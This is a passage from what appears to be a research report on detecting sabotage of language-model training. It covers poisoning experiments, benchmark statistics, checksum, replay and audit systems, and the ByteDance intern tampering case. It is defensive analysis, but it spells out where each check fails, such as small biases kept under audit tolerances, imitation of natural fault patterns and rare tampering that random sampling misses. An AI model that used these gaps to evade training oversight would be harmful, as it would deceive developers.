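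The damage may not always stay within the targeted area. When Rahaman's team compared its method with an older attack on CIFAR-10, the model's overall test accuracy ended at 56%, whereas the same type of network reached 87% to 95% in the study's other experiments. Shorter training may explain part of that gap. The attack also does more than suppress performance in one area, because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives there.

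### What experiments on language models show

Very little published work demonstrates selective suppression in large language models. The closest experiments add an unwanted behaviour instead of removing a skill.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model mention something the attacker chose, such as a particular country, whenever it did one kind of creative writing task. The task itself was the only trigger needed. Under the settings that worked best for each model, 11 of the 12 models made the chosen mention in more than 70% of their outputs. The average over all settings was 39%.

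Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point and at most 3.4. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Sun and colleagues chose creative writing because planted content would stand out in mathematics or multiple-choice questions, so their results may not be good evidence of whether someone could weaken a model's mathematics without anyone noticing.

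*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) tested whether apparently harmless text could make a model biased. In one experiment, the share of biased answers about people's social and economic status rose by 61.6 points from 18.8%. Scores on tests of science, school mathematics and programming typically changed by at most 0.1 points, and the study concludes that capability tests alone would miss the attack.

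These experiments show that one behaviour can change greatly while general scores barely move. They do not show that anyone can remove a model's skill in advanced chemistry, for example, without weakening its other scientific skills. Skills in a language model overlap, so removing one may be harder than adding a habit.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: an announced loss of skill

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it provided a rare public measurement of selective suppression. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse once anyone could download the parameters. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, while the released model solved 81%.

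If nobody had announced the cuts, outsiders would probably not have noticed the drop. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the released model still looked like a large improvement. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports "consistent gains in every domain", and hacking did improve. A comparison with a competitor would not have raised suspicion either, because the released model was only five points behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

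The version with the cuts failed 19% of tasks, and the loss is obvious only by comparison with the version without them, which failed 9.5%. A developer whose run was sabotaged would not have the second version. To notice the loss, they would need a forecast accurate enough to show that the model should have scored 90.5% rather than 81%, on a skill where the previous model scored 33.3%.

The example probably understates what a saboteur with early access could do. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so leaving material out of that training could not remove what K3 had already learned. On the other hand, Moonshot removed the material openly, so it did not have to hide the change from its own engineers.

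Larger gaps are easier to find. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the earlier K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most serious level, full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

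*The Decoder's Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3 did well on general benchmarks and suggests a possible reason for the gap, which is that Moonshot may have trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of that skill. This explanation rests on a US official's allegation, but it shows how a model could acquire a narrow weakness without sabotage.

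### How many test questions a small drop requires

Whether benchmarks reveal sabotage as easily as Banerjee and Aarne expect depends on the size of the drop and the number of questions. Suppose that two models answer separate sets of questions, and that their true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each model must answer about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

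questions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real drop four times out of five. For a drop from 50% to 48%,

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\times(0.25+0.2496)}{0.02^2}\approx 9{,}800$$

The test needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong carry information about the difference in accuracy. If those make up a share $\psi$ of the test, the number needed falls to about $7.84\,\psi/(p_1-p_2)^2$. The table assumes $\psi = 0.2$.

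| Drop from 50% | Separate questions, per model | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 630 |
| 10 points | 385 | 155 |

Testing the models on the same questions helps most when they are closely related, such as successive checkpoints. Separately trained models may give different answers more often, since even reordering the training examples changed many answers in Ma's experiments. Adding questions also does not reduce the differences between runs that were not sabotaged.

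Specialised tests are often far too small to detect drops of this size. Detecting Moonshot's fall from 90.5% to 81% with 80% power would take about 210 separate tasks per model. With 41 tasks, as in ExploitBench, the chance of detecting it would be about 24%. UK AISI / CAISI note that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability has an unusually wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

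Researchers who study attacks sometimes use small tests too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study of backdoors, used 100 questions per benchmark to check whether poisoning had damaged a model's general abilities. A test of that size can show whether the model still works, but when accuracy is near 50%, it reliably detects only drops of about 12 points or more, even if the poisoned and clean models answer the same questions and differ on a fifth of them.

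Because a saboteur can choose any one area, the developer must check them all. If a developer tests 50 areas and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate in each, it should expect two or three false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, it must make each test stricter, and detecting a two-point drop in one area then takes about 21,300 questions instead of 9,800. Fifty areas would need more than a million. Some of the losses that Banerjee and Aarne have in mind, such as a model becoming less able to act on its own or less aware of its situation, are also hard to turn into thousands of independent questions.

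### Forecasts from smaller models

A developer can also forecast the loss or score in each area from small runs, as it does for the overall loss. A shortfall in chemistry alone would stand out even if the average matched its forecast. Loss is usually the better measure because every token provides some information, while a difficult question may show only that all the small models failed.

Forecasts miss a fault that the small models share. If a saboteur removes most of the chemistry from the corpus before any training, the small models will be weak at chemistry, the forecast will predict a weak large model, and the large model will match it. Forecasting works better against tampering that affects only the large run. To detect tampering with the shared data, the developer would have to compare its small models with earlier generations or with models trained on an independently prepared corpus.

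### Tests at each checkpoint

Regular tests during training let engineers compare a model with its earlier checkpoints. If a skill suddenly declines between two checkpoints, engineers know roughly which period of training to search for a cause, and they may have a healthy copy to restart from. Because the two checkpoints are similar, using the same questions for both also greatly reduces the amount of testing needed.

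A model that never learns a skill shows no decline. Its score stays low, as it would for a skill that normally develops late. Engineers can recognise the problem only if they know when the skill should appear, for example from an earlier model trained on similar data.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Testing 50 areas at each of 100 checkpoints gives about 5,000 comparisons, of which about 250 would look significant at the 5% level by chance. It makes more sense to look for declines that persist over several checkpoints, then retest those areas with new questions. This would miss little of importance, since a skill that recovers by itself does not weaken the finished model.

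Some skills are hard to test until pretraining is over. A model that has learned only to predict text may be unable to complete a long programming task, even if it has much of the necessary knowledge. Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro across hundreds of domains after the original K3 was complete. If a model improves less than expected in one domain during such training, the cause may be the training itself or pretraining data that someone removed months earlier.

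## Checks that catch a wrong computation whatever its cause

Developers can check a model's calculations while it trains, as well as running benchmarks, which measure damage after it has happened and can miss small losses of skill. If a machine multiplies two matrices and gets the wrong answer, developers can catch the error by comparing it with a trusted answer, whether a worn circuit, a bug or an intruder caused it. They do not have to guess which skill a saboteur wanted to damage.

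It is hard to get a trusted answer to check the computation against. Repeating the whole run on a second, clean cluster would provide one, but would double the cost. The methods below cost less, and each requires trusting something different.

### Checksums

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. To check a product $AB$, the software can add up each of its rows and compare the totals with those from a shorter calculation:

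$$(AB)\mathbf{1}=A(B\mathbf{1})$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. A shorter way to get these sums is to add up the rows of $B$, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply $A$ by the result: $1\times11+2\times15=41$ and $3\times11+4\times15=93$. If a chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of $AB$ adds up to 97 instead of 93, so the mismatch also shows which row is wrong.

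Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations and checking the result takes about $4n^2$, so for $n=4{,}096$ the check adds roughly 0.05% to the arithmetic. The actual overhead is higher because the numbers must also be moved through memory.

Rounding makes the comparison inexact. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers around 100 are 0.5 apart, so rounding can shift each entry by up to 0.25. In the sum of a row of 4,096 entries of that size, the shifts mostly cancel, but they typically leave a discrepancy of about 9. A limit loose enough to avoid constant false alarms would therefore miss real errors, such as an error of 5 in one entry.

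Lei and colleagues avoided this problem in AEGIS, the detector that ByteDance ran for 35 million GPU-hours. Modern GPUs add up the products in a 32-bit format and round to bfloat16 only at the end, so AEGIS computes its totals before the rounding. In fault-injection tests, these totals caught nearly all errors of a size that bfloat16 totals missed. Errors had to be about 10,000 times larger before the bfloat16 totals caught as high a share of them.

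AEGIS uses a similar identity for attention. In the backward pass, attention receives a gradient for its outputs, $dO$, and computes one for the values, $dV$. Because each word's attention weights add up to one, the columns of both gradients must have the same totals:

$$\mathbf{1}^{T}dV=\mathbf{1}^{T}dO$$

Attention weights still add up to one when the queries or keys are wrong, so checking their sum doesn't catch that. These errors did the most lasting damage in Xia's experiments and need a separate check.

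A checksum confirms only that the machine multiplied correctly. If someone changed $A$ or $B$ beforehand, the product and the checksum are both computed from the altered numbers, so they agree. The check would also miss a malicious add-on that changes a gradient after a correct multiplication.

### Checking during training, confirming later

AEGIS runs a quick check during training and a slower one when the GPU has spare capacity. The quick check runs immediately after a multiplication and compares the checksum discrepancy with a limit that adjusts to recent rounding errors. If the discrepancy exceeds the limit, AEGIS saves the worst row and the inputs needed to recompute it, because training would otherwise overwrite them.

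In pipeline training, GPUs often wait for results from other stages. AEGIS uses these gaps to repeat the saved calculation and compare the results bit by bit. A healthy chip gives the same bits both times, even if its rounding error was unusually large, so a mismatch confirms a fault. AEGIS also reserves a little time at the end of each step for repeats that did not fit into the gaps. After a confirmed fault, engineers remove the GPU and restart from a checkpoint.

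Another check compares results that training already computes twice. To save memory, training software discards many intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. AEGIS calculates a short number, called a fingerprint, from all the bits of each version and compares the two fingerprints. This check caught 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, and the checksums and related warnings caught six.

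AEGIS computed only some of the checksums in production, which held the slowdown to 0.86%. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs with all the checksums switched on, the average slowdown was as high as 2.35%. AEGIS was also run on eight machines with known faults and caught all eight, though no single method caught them all.

The repeat runs on the same GPU as the original computation, so the check misses a fault that produces exactly the same error both times. A separate warning, which compares each GPU's discrepancy with those of GPUs doing the same operation, may catch some of these cases. Eleven of its 21 warnings led to the discovery of reproducible faults, and six came from one GPU with a suspected fault that no offline test could reproduce. Three others came early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms.

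### Running every operation twice

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole calculation by running every operation twice. It uses the recomputation that saves memory as the second run, and fits the remaining repeats into idle GPU time. It reports an overhead of 3–14% compared with unprotected training. That is several times the overhead of AEGIS, but *SpareTrain* covers operations that AEGIS leaves unchecked, such as the one in which the GPU that ByteDance missed made its error. The tests used at most 32 GPUs, so the overhead on thousands is uncertain.

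Xia and colleagues compromise by duplicating only the queries and keys. Their scheme compares each machine with the median of the others to spot abnormal growth elsewhere in the forward pass.

Duplication on one machine offers little protection against altered software. The machine runs the same altered calculation twice and gets the same result.

### What deterministic training requires

Comparing results from different machines can catch an error that a faulty chip would repeat if it reran the computation, but this works best if healthy machines produce identical bits. They usually do not, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, and during training thousands of processors add numbers in whatever order they finish. For example, bfloat16 numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 and then adding 1 again gives 256, but adding the two ones together first gives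 258.

To make training deterministic, engineers have to fix the choices that could otherwise vary between runs. They record the random seeds used to shuffle the data so that a replay shuffles it the same way. They stop software libraries from testing several versions of an operation and choosing the fastest. Communication software must combine gradients in the same pattern every time, even when a network fault would make another pattern faster. Checkpoints must also include the state of the random-number generators and the position in the data.

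Zheng and colleagues found that under these restrictions, step times at ByteDance stayed within 0.01% of those in ordinary training, and debugging took 70% less time. The comparison leaves out the setup work, which included rewriting some operations by hand.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who also worked with ByteDance, are more cautious in *OpGuard*. They consider determinism across an entire system fragile, especially when the system mixes GPU generations, because one library update can break it. The two views are compatible, since Zheng's team needs identical results from one job's software on similar machines, while Zhou's team also wants to compare different software versions and kinds of hardware.

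### Finding the faulty machine by replay

SDCHunter, the diagnostic system that Zheng's team built, starts when a job crashes or its loss behaves strangely. It returns to a recent checkpoint and splits the cluster into two groups, each with complete copies of the model. Both groups then process the same batches. Whenever one pipeline stage passes results to the next, SDCHunter computes a hash, or fingerprint, of those results in each group and compares the two.

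This slows the replay by about 3%. Hashing after every operation would locate an error more precisely, but in one test it added 684% to the running time. It also changed the timing enough that two faulty GPUs made fewer errors than usual.

If the groups disagree, either could be wrong, so a third group on spare healthy machines repeats the work. SDCHunter removes the machines whose results differ from the majority, and training can resume within an hour. It replays the failed step offline on the suspect machines and on healthy ones, this time hashing every intermediate result. The first mismatch identifies the faulty operation and the GPU that ran it. ByteDance has found 40 defective GPUs this way.

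When Zheng's team injected faults, SDCHunter caught 91% of them, on average three steps after they occurred. Monitoring the loss caught 16%, after an average of 127 steps. SDCHunter also caught every defective GPU in a set from production, but that set included only GPUs already confirmed to be defective.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, ByteRobust, that leaves replay until last. It first removes machines with obvious faults, then tries a simple restart, then undoes recent code changes. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, these steps resolved about 33%, 23% and 9% of failures, and only 1.2% required replay. This order makes sense for resuming training quickly, but when a restart solves the problem, ByteRobust treats the fault as temporary, so nobody learns whether someone caused it.

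ByteRobust's replay finds one bad machine in two rounds. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, for example, the first round divides them into six groups of consecutive numbers. The second round groups them by the remainder when their number is divided by six. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails in the first round and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second, the bad machine is 13, the only one in both groups.

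The method gives ambiguous results if several machines are faulty. If machines 13 and 20 were both faulty, the method would also flag machine 14, which shares a group with 13 in the first round and with 20 in the second. Wan and colleagues typically found only one faulty machine per incident, but a saboteur might control several.

Reproducing rare errors by replay takes a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues estimate that using the standard method to find a GPU whose fault shows up once in 10,000 steps would take almost three times as much computation as the whole training run.

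### Finding the first operation that differs

SDCHunter compares machines that run the same software, so it cannot expose an error in that software. OpGuard lets engineers choose the reference run, which can use an older version of the code, different settings, or another training framework, as long as both runs should compute the same model.

OpGuard first runs each version briefly to find operations they share, such as attention or normalization. Frameworks may implement these differently, but each operation should end with the same result. OpGuard then fingerprints the inputs and outputs of every shared operation during a longer run. It matches the two logs, ignoring steps that appear in only one, and looks for the first pair of fingerprints that differ. It then compares the full data to confirm the mismatch. Everything before that point is identical bit for bit, so engineers can concentrate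 on one operation.

A ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs had a bug that called for this kind of search. An alarm on the gradient went off after more than 3,000 steps, and engineers spent five days on experiments without finding the cause. With OpGuard, they found it in about 15 minutes. The cause was an operation in PyTorch, a widely used training library, that occasionally corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, depending on the timing of processes running at the same time. The loss at first differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. The bug had been in PyTorch for seven years. If someone had planted it, the same comparison would have found it, provided that the reference used clean code.

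OpGuard slows training by 25–45% in its usual debugging mode and by 80–95% when it checks every operation. A lighter mode for detecting hardware faults checks only communication between machines, slows training by about 1%, and can run continuously. OpGuard has found 21 faulty machines that had passed the vendors' tests.

The comparison can also fail to find the cause. When a change to data preparation altered the model's inputs, the first operation that OpGuard could compare was already wrong because the error had started earlier. In another case, a failure on 1,024 machines did not recur when engineers replayed the job on 512, because they had left out the faulty machine. A clean replay on part of a cluster therefore does not rule out a fault in the rest.

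New models usually produce two to ten harmless mismatches at first, for example in unused memory, and engineers add rules to ignore them. Those rules need the same protection as the training code, because a rule written carelessly or maliciously could hide a real difference.

### Auditing an untrusted provider

The systems described so far assume that the organisation running the checks also controls the machines. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model but does not trust that company to do the work properly. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and their order, the random seeds and the training settings. The company trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps.

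The provider then commits to these states by posting cryptographic hashes on a blockchain, a public record that it cannot later change. The intervals that a committee will replay are drawn at random only after this, so the provider cannot choose to behave well only in those intervals.

The committee may have different GPUs, so it must allow for differences in rounding. To set the tolerance, someone runs the declared procedure honestly on several kinds of GPU before the job starts and records how much each number in the gradients differs. Su's team used ten kinds of GPU and tripled the differences to get the limit. An interval passes if its differences stay below the limit at every percentile checked, so averaging cannot mask a large change to a few numbers. Even without the tripling, the limit rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. The tripled limit rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals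 when reused for a different dataset.

In tests, the provider skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, lowered the precision or altered the inputs. OVIG caught all four. The gradient differences exceeded the limit by average factors that ranged from about 700 to more than two million.

Su's team also tested an attacker who knew the limit and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limit allowed. With no check, the attack changed 86 of 100 predictions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under OVIG it changed none, because the strongest push that passed the check was about a millionth of full strength.

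The tolerance may matter more over a long run. Su and colleagues suggest that customers can accept pushes of up to about a ten-thousandth of full strength when they choose how often to save the state. Over a million steps, pushes of that size in one direction would add up to 100 full-strength pushes, about as many as the unchecked attack used. Ordinary training would probably undo some of the effect, but the experiment manipulated only 100 steps, so it does not show how much a small, steady bias could damage a model while staying within the limit. OVIG also excludes attacks on the optimizer's running averages.

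With a five-member committee that replays 5% of the intervals, OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation, not counting the calibration. If a provider tampers with one interval, there is a 5% chance that it will be checked. If it tampers with 20, the chance that at least one will be checked is about 64%. OVIG makes up for the unchecked intervals by requiring a deposit, which a provider forfeits if it fails a check. In Su's example, a deposit of about \$493 is enough.

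That might deter a company that wants to save on computing, but a saboteur may care much more about the damage than about the money. If the chance of detection is 5% and the audit wrongly rejects honest work 0.5% of the time, OVIG's formula requires a deposit of roughly

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05-0.005}\approx21$$

times what the sabotage is worth to the provider.

### Auditing a developer's own run

A developer with identical chips and deterministic software can compare results exactly, with no tolerance. It could combine this with OVIG's rule that machines commit to their results before anyone chooses what to check. Suppose a run uses 156 copies of the model, each on 64 GPUs, and logs a hash of every copy's gradient in a record that the training machines cannot edit. At each step, a trusted group of 64 GPUs could recompute the gradient of one randomly chosen copy. This would add $1/156$, or about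 0.6%, to the computation.

If one copy sent a biased gradient at every step, the chance of missing it for $n$ steps would be

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{156}\right)^n$$

which falls below 1% after about 720 steps. The size of the bias would make no difference. Robust aggregation can let through a small change that looks like ordinary variation, but in an exact comparison even one wrong bit counts. Steady tampering, which is hard to see in a loss curve, would therefore be easy to find. If the copy sent false gradients at only ten steps of the whole run, however, the audit would catch it only about 6% of the time.

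This calculation assumes that the trusted group starts from the correct parameters, data and code. It also leaves out the resources needed to set up the record and keep the trusted group secure.

### Which points of access the checks cover

The table shows how each system's design applies to the four points of access. The entries are inferences from how the systems work, since only OVIG's tests included deliberate tampering.

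| System | Corrupted machine | Altered message on a link | Altered training software | Insider's change to data or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Yes, in the operations it checks | No | Only if repeated results differ | No |
| SpareTrain | Yes, unless both runs err alike | No | Only if repeated results differ | No |
| SDCHunter | Yes, if the error recurs | Yes, if it recurs | No, if both groups run the same code | No |
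| ByteRobust | Usually one machine at a time | Possibly, if it recurs | Only if undoing recent changes cures a visible failure | No |
| OpGuard | Yes, if the replay includes the machine | Yes, if it recurs | Yes, with a clean reference | Only if the reference has the original data and settings |
| OVIG | Yes, in replayed intervals | Yes, if it affects a saved state | Yes, if the committee runs clean code | Yes for the provider, no for the customer |

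Replaying training on clean machines exposes a corrupted machine or link, but not a change that the replay also uses. If an insider removes chemistry texts from the corpus or lowers the learning rate in the official settings, a perfect replay produces the same weak model. A replay from a damaged checkpoint also starts with the damage. A data loader that changes the order of examples is easier to catch, because a clean machine can compute the intended order from the seed.

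SDCHunter's design assumes that at least one of the groups is healthy. Zheng and colleagues consider this reasonable because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. Sabotage can affect many machines together, and malware has already corrupted all the machines used in a comparison. If all the groups return the same wrong answer, SDCHunter falls back on machines known to be good and on vendor diagnostics. Those machines help only if the saboteur has not tampered with them or the software they run.

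ByteDance found no silent corruption from communication between machines. Lei and colleagues suggest that error checks in the network explain this. These checks protect against accidental errors, but someone who deliberately changes a message can usually recompute the check value to match, so links need authentication with a secret key.

A delayed or missing message contains no wrong number to detect. Training across distant sites is also harder to replay. Decoupled DiLoCo merges updates from whichever sites are ready, so replaying a run exactly requires a record of which updates the run merged, in what order, and how it weighted them.

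An intruder might stop interfering when a replay begins. SDCHunter and ByteRobust compare groups during the replay, so the groups' results would then match. Comparing the replay with hashes from the original run would still reveal the earlier tampering, because the clean replay would produce different hashes.

The fingerprints are also untested against deliberate changes. AEGIS and OpGuard use simple fingerprints that are fast to compute and suit accidental errors. Xia's team adds a second fingerprint that depends on each number's position, because changes in different places can otherwise cancel out. Cryptographic hashes like those in OVIG would give stronger protection, but the low overheads of AEGIS and OpGuard apply only to simple fingerprints. A stronger hash would not help if the intruder controlled the software that computes it, so the comparison has to take place on a machine the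 intruder cannot reach.

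## Telling sabotage from accident

If a clean replay gives a different answer from the original run, the developer knows that a computation went wrong. A worn chip, a bug or a disloyal employee could have caused it. To call it sabotage, the developer also needs evidence that someone acted on purpose, and to do anything about it, evidence of who that was. Few kinds of evidence help with all of this:

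| Evidence | Was a computation wrong? | Was it deliberate? | Who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve and benchmarks | Sometimes | No | No |
| Exact replay on trusted machines | Yes, for the replayed steps | Seldom | No, though it can locate the machine |
| Hardware tests | Only if the chip fails | A failure suggests an accident | No |
| Comparison of installed software with an official copy | It can explain an error | Often | No |
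| Login and change records | No | Sometimes | They identify an account, which someone else may have used |

### Indistinguishable to whom?

Whether sabotage looks like bad luck depends on what the observer can see. A customer sees only the finished model. An engineer on duty also sees the loss and the size of the gradient, and a team that can replay the run can compare every number. Tampering may be invisible to the customer and the engineer but obvious to that team.

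To make this precise, consider the best test that an observer could apply to the information available. Its advantage is

$$A=\max\,(\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate})$$

If $A=0$, every test flags tampered and honest runs equally often, so that observer can't tell them apart. If $A=1$, some test separates them perfectly.

Suppose an observer sees only the final loss. Honest runs have normally distributed losses with standard deviation $s$, and tampering raises the loss by $0.2s$. The best test puts its cut-off halfway between the two averages. It flags 54% of tampered runs but also 46% of honest ones, so the difference between these rates, $A$, is only 0.08. With a deterministic replay, an honest run always matches the replay, while a tampered run differs from it starting at the first altered step. For the same tampering, $A$ is 1, as long as the replay covers that step and uses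 clean software.

In tests of Xia and colleagues' protection scheme, how many faults were caught depended heavily on the check. When faults changed ten values in the forward pass, the scheme caught 43% of them on a Llama model and 41% on a Qwen model. When faults changed 100,000 values, it caught 86% and 78%. The scheme computes the queries and keys twice, and it caught every fault that directly hit them, even when only ten values were wrong. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps.

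An observer must also know how runs behave without sabotage, so a laboratory that has trained its largest model only once may be unable to apply the best test, even if its logs contain the necessary information.

### What natural faults look like

Defective chips behave in characteristic ways, and a saboteur who wanted to pass for one would have to match them.

Hardware faults tend to recur on the same chip. The 18 incidents that AEGIS confirmed at ByteDance came from only 13 GPUs. Tyagi and colleagues describe "unhealthy nodes" that make errors consistently or sporadically under heavy load, because of hidden manufacturing defects, ageing circuits, or aggressive voltage and frequency settings. If errors move around the cluster, the cause is more likely to be something the machines share. But altered software on one machine also produces errors only on that machine. To tell it from a hardware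 fault, engineers can move the suspect GPU to another server and see whether the errors follow it, or reinstall the software from a trusted copy and see whether they stop.

Natural faults also depend on the input. One of the GPUs in Zheng's sample multiplied wrongly only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. A circuit can react to numbers, heat and voltage, but not to who submitted the job. If two teams run the same calculations on the same machines and only one team's jobs fail, a worn circuit probably isn't the cause. A bug in that team's code is a better explanation, and investigators should rule it out before they suspect sabotage.

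Ageing causes faults in different chips at different times. In Zheng's sample, 40% of the faults appeared after about a year of service, and most faulty chips got worse. Errors that begin on many machines on the same day therefore suggest a software update, a power problem or tampering. Errors that stop when an employee loses access are more suspicious, but intermittent faults can also disappear for a while, for example after a reboot.

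Errors from a real defect also form patterns. Tung and colleagues ran three million simulator-hours of fault simulations and found that wrong values form clusters that line up with warps, the groups of threads that a GPU runs together. Someone who corrupted values at random would leave a different pattern. But the natural pattern is now public and a saboteur could imitate it, so a match does not prove that the fault was accidental.

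A hardware test seems the obvious way to settle the matter, but a pass proves little. Suppose that an investigator considers a faulty chip and some other cause equally likely, and the chip then passes the vendor's diagnostic. Wan and colleagues found that this diagnostic caught 70% of silent-corruption faults in production. If healthy chips always pass, the probability that the chip is faulty falls from 50% to

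$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+1}\approx23\%$$

For machines like the eight Lei's team studied, of which the vendor's tests caught only two, it falls to 43%. A pass is therefore not enough to conclude that a person was responsible.

A chip that fails a hardware test is evidence of an accident, but the defect explains only the errors that came from that chip. A long run on thousands of GPUs usually includes some silent data corruption, so investigators would probably find a defective chip whether or not there was a saboteur.

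Repairs can destroy evidence too. To save time, Wan's team responds to some failures by removing a whole group of machines, even though usually only one or two are faulty. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, the group is typically eight machines. This gets training going again, but it doesn't establish which machine failed or why. In another case, a diagnostic accidentally removed a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency, and the GPUs then slowed down unexpectedly. An engineer who saw the slowdown without knowing about the diagnostic could easily have suspected interference.

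### The ByteDance intern case

ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with model training. Fortune (2024) reported that the company confirmed this publicly in October, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media. In a statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance accused the intern of having "maliciously interfered" with a research project of its commercial technology team, and said its commercial products and large models were unaffected.

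The company then sued for 8 million yuan (\$1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (TechNode, 2024). It alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

The former intern admits interfering but disputes most of the rest. In a podcast in October 2026, which the Chinese outlet Zimubang (字母榜, 2026) compared with other accounts, he said that another intern had been taking up GPUs and stopping colleagues' jobs. He stopped or froze that intern's programs in return, using code that a GPT model had written for him. He called this wrong and said that he had apologised. Soon after the podcast, former colleagues published a much longer account, which contradicts him on almost every point:

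| | Former intern | ByteDance | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About five times in about ten days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| Target | One intern's jobs | A research project | Two projects, the larger one a team effort to build a video-generation model |
| Method | Stopping or freezing jobs | Writing and altering code | Altering a model file and shared training software |
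| Motive | Protecting colleagues | Anger over resources | Competition for GPUs |

The scale is also disputed. Online posts claimed that the tampering affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost over ten million dollars. ByteDance called these figures a serious exaggeration. Even in the colleagues' account, the first project used fewer than 100 GPUs. Z Finance (2026), which retells that account and warns that it is one-sided, puts the second project at about 100 machines with several hundred GPUs.

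The court of first instance found a breach of contract and ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan, rejecting ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology, according to Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he must also forfeit all his wages, according to an earlier Phoenix Tech report. He described the 500,000 yuan as equal to three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are in addition to that sum. In mid-October 2026, ByteDance's appeal was still pending and the full judgment had not been published. No court had upheld the colleagues' wider allegations, and Zimubang found no public response from the five people named at the end of their document. Phoenix Tech checked the background of three who vouched for the document and found that two were joint first authors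 on the larger project.

If the colleagues' account is accurate, the tampering passed for ordinary trouble for more than four months. In the smaller project, images came out badly, and the researcher in charge spent weeks adjusting settings and checking storage. The problem disappeared after he downloaded a fresh copy of a model the project used to process text. Nobody worked out at the time what was wrong with the old copy, though comparing the two files might have exposed the tampering in the spring.

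At first, the larger project broke down every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours, and loss spikes became frequent. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. One machine in about a hundred produced wildly wrong numbers in the cluster but then passed its tests when run alone, as many truly defective GPUs do. The team could not tell whether the cause was hardware, data, settings or code. According to the colleagues, the intern attended the debugging meetings, so he knew what they planned to check next.

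On 30 July, a team member happened to find that someone had altered part of PyTorch, the training library, on one of the machines. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. By the colleagues' account, the intern told his manager that he had wanted to study the code, and the team dropped the matter for the day. The next day, another colleague found suspicious programs in the intern's personal directory, and the team began matching them to the faults of the previous months.

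Loss spikes and crashes showed only that something was wrong. The altered library was stronger evidence of sabotage, because it suggested that someone had caused the problems deliberately. The login records were weak evidence of who was responsible, since stolen credentials would have left the same records. Checks like those ByteDance's engineers have since described might have located the altered machine sooner, because altered software on one machine makes its results differ from those of the machines around it.

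The admission alone proves that an insider at a major AI company deliberately disrupted model training. But stopping jobs is a visible way to cause delay, and even the colleagues mainly describe failures that engineers noticed. Their account is little evidence of whether a saboteur could make a large language model slightly worse without anyone noticing. One discovered case also doesn't show how many remain undiscovered.

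Openly destroying a model leaves less doubt about what happened. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press, describes Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, in which the main offence was deletion and an engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. A developer whose files have vanished knows at once that it has suffered a loss and can start by asking who had access.

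### fast16 and the corrupted second opinion

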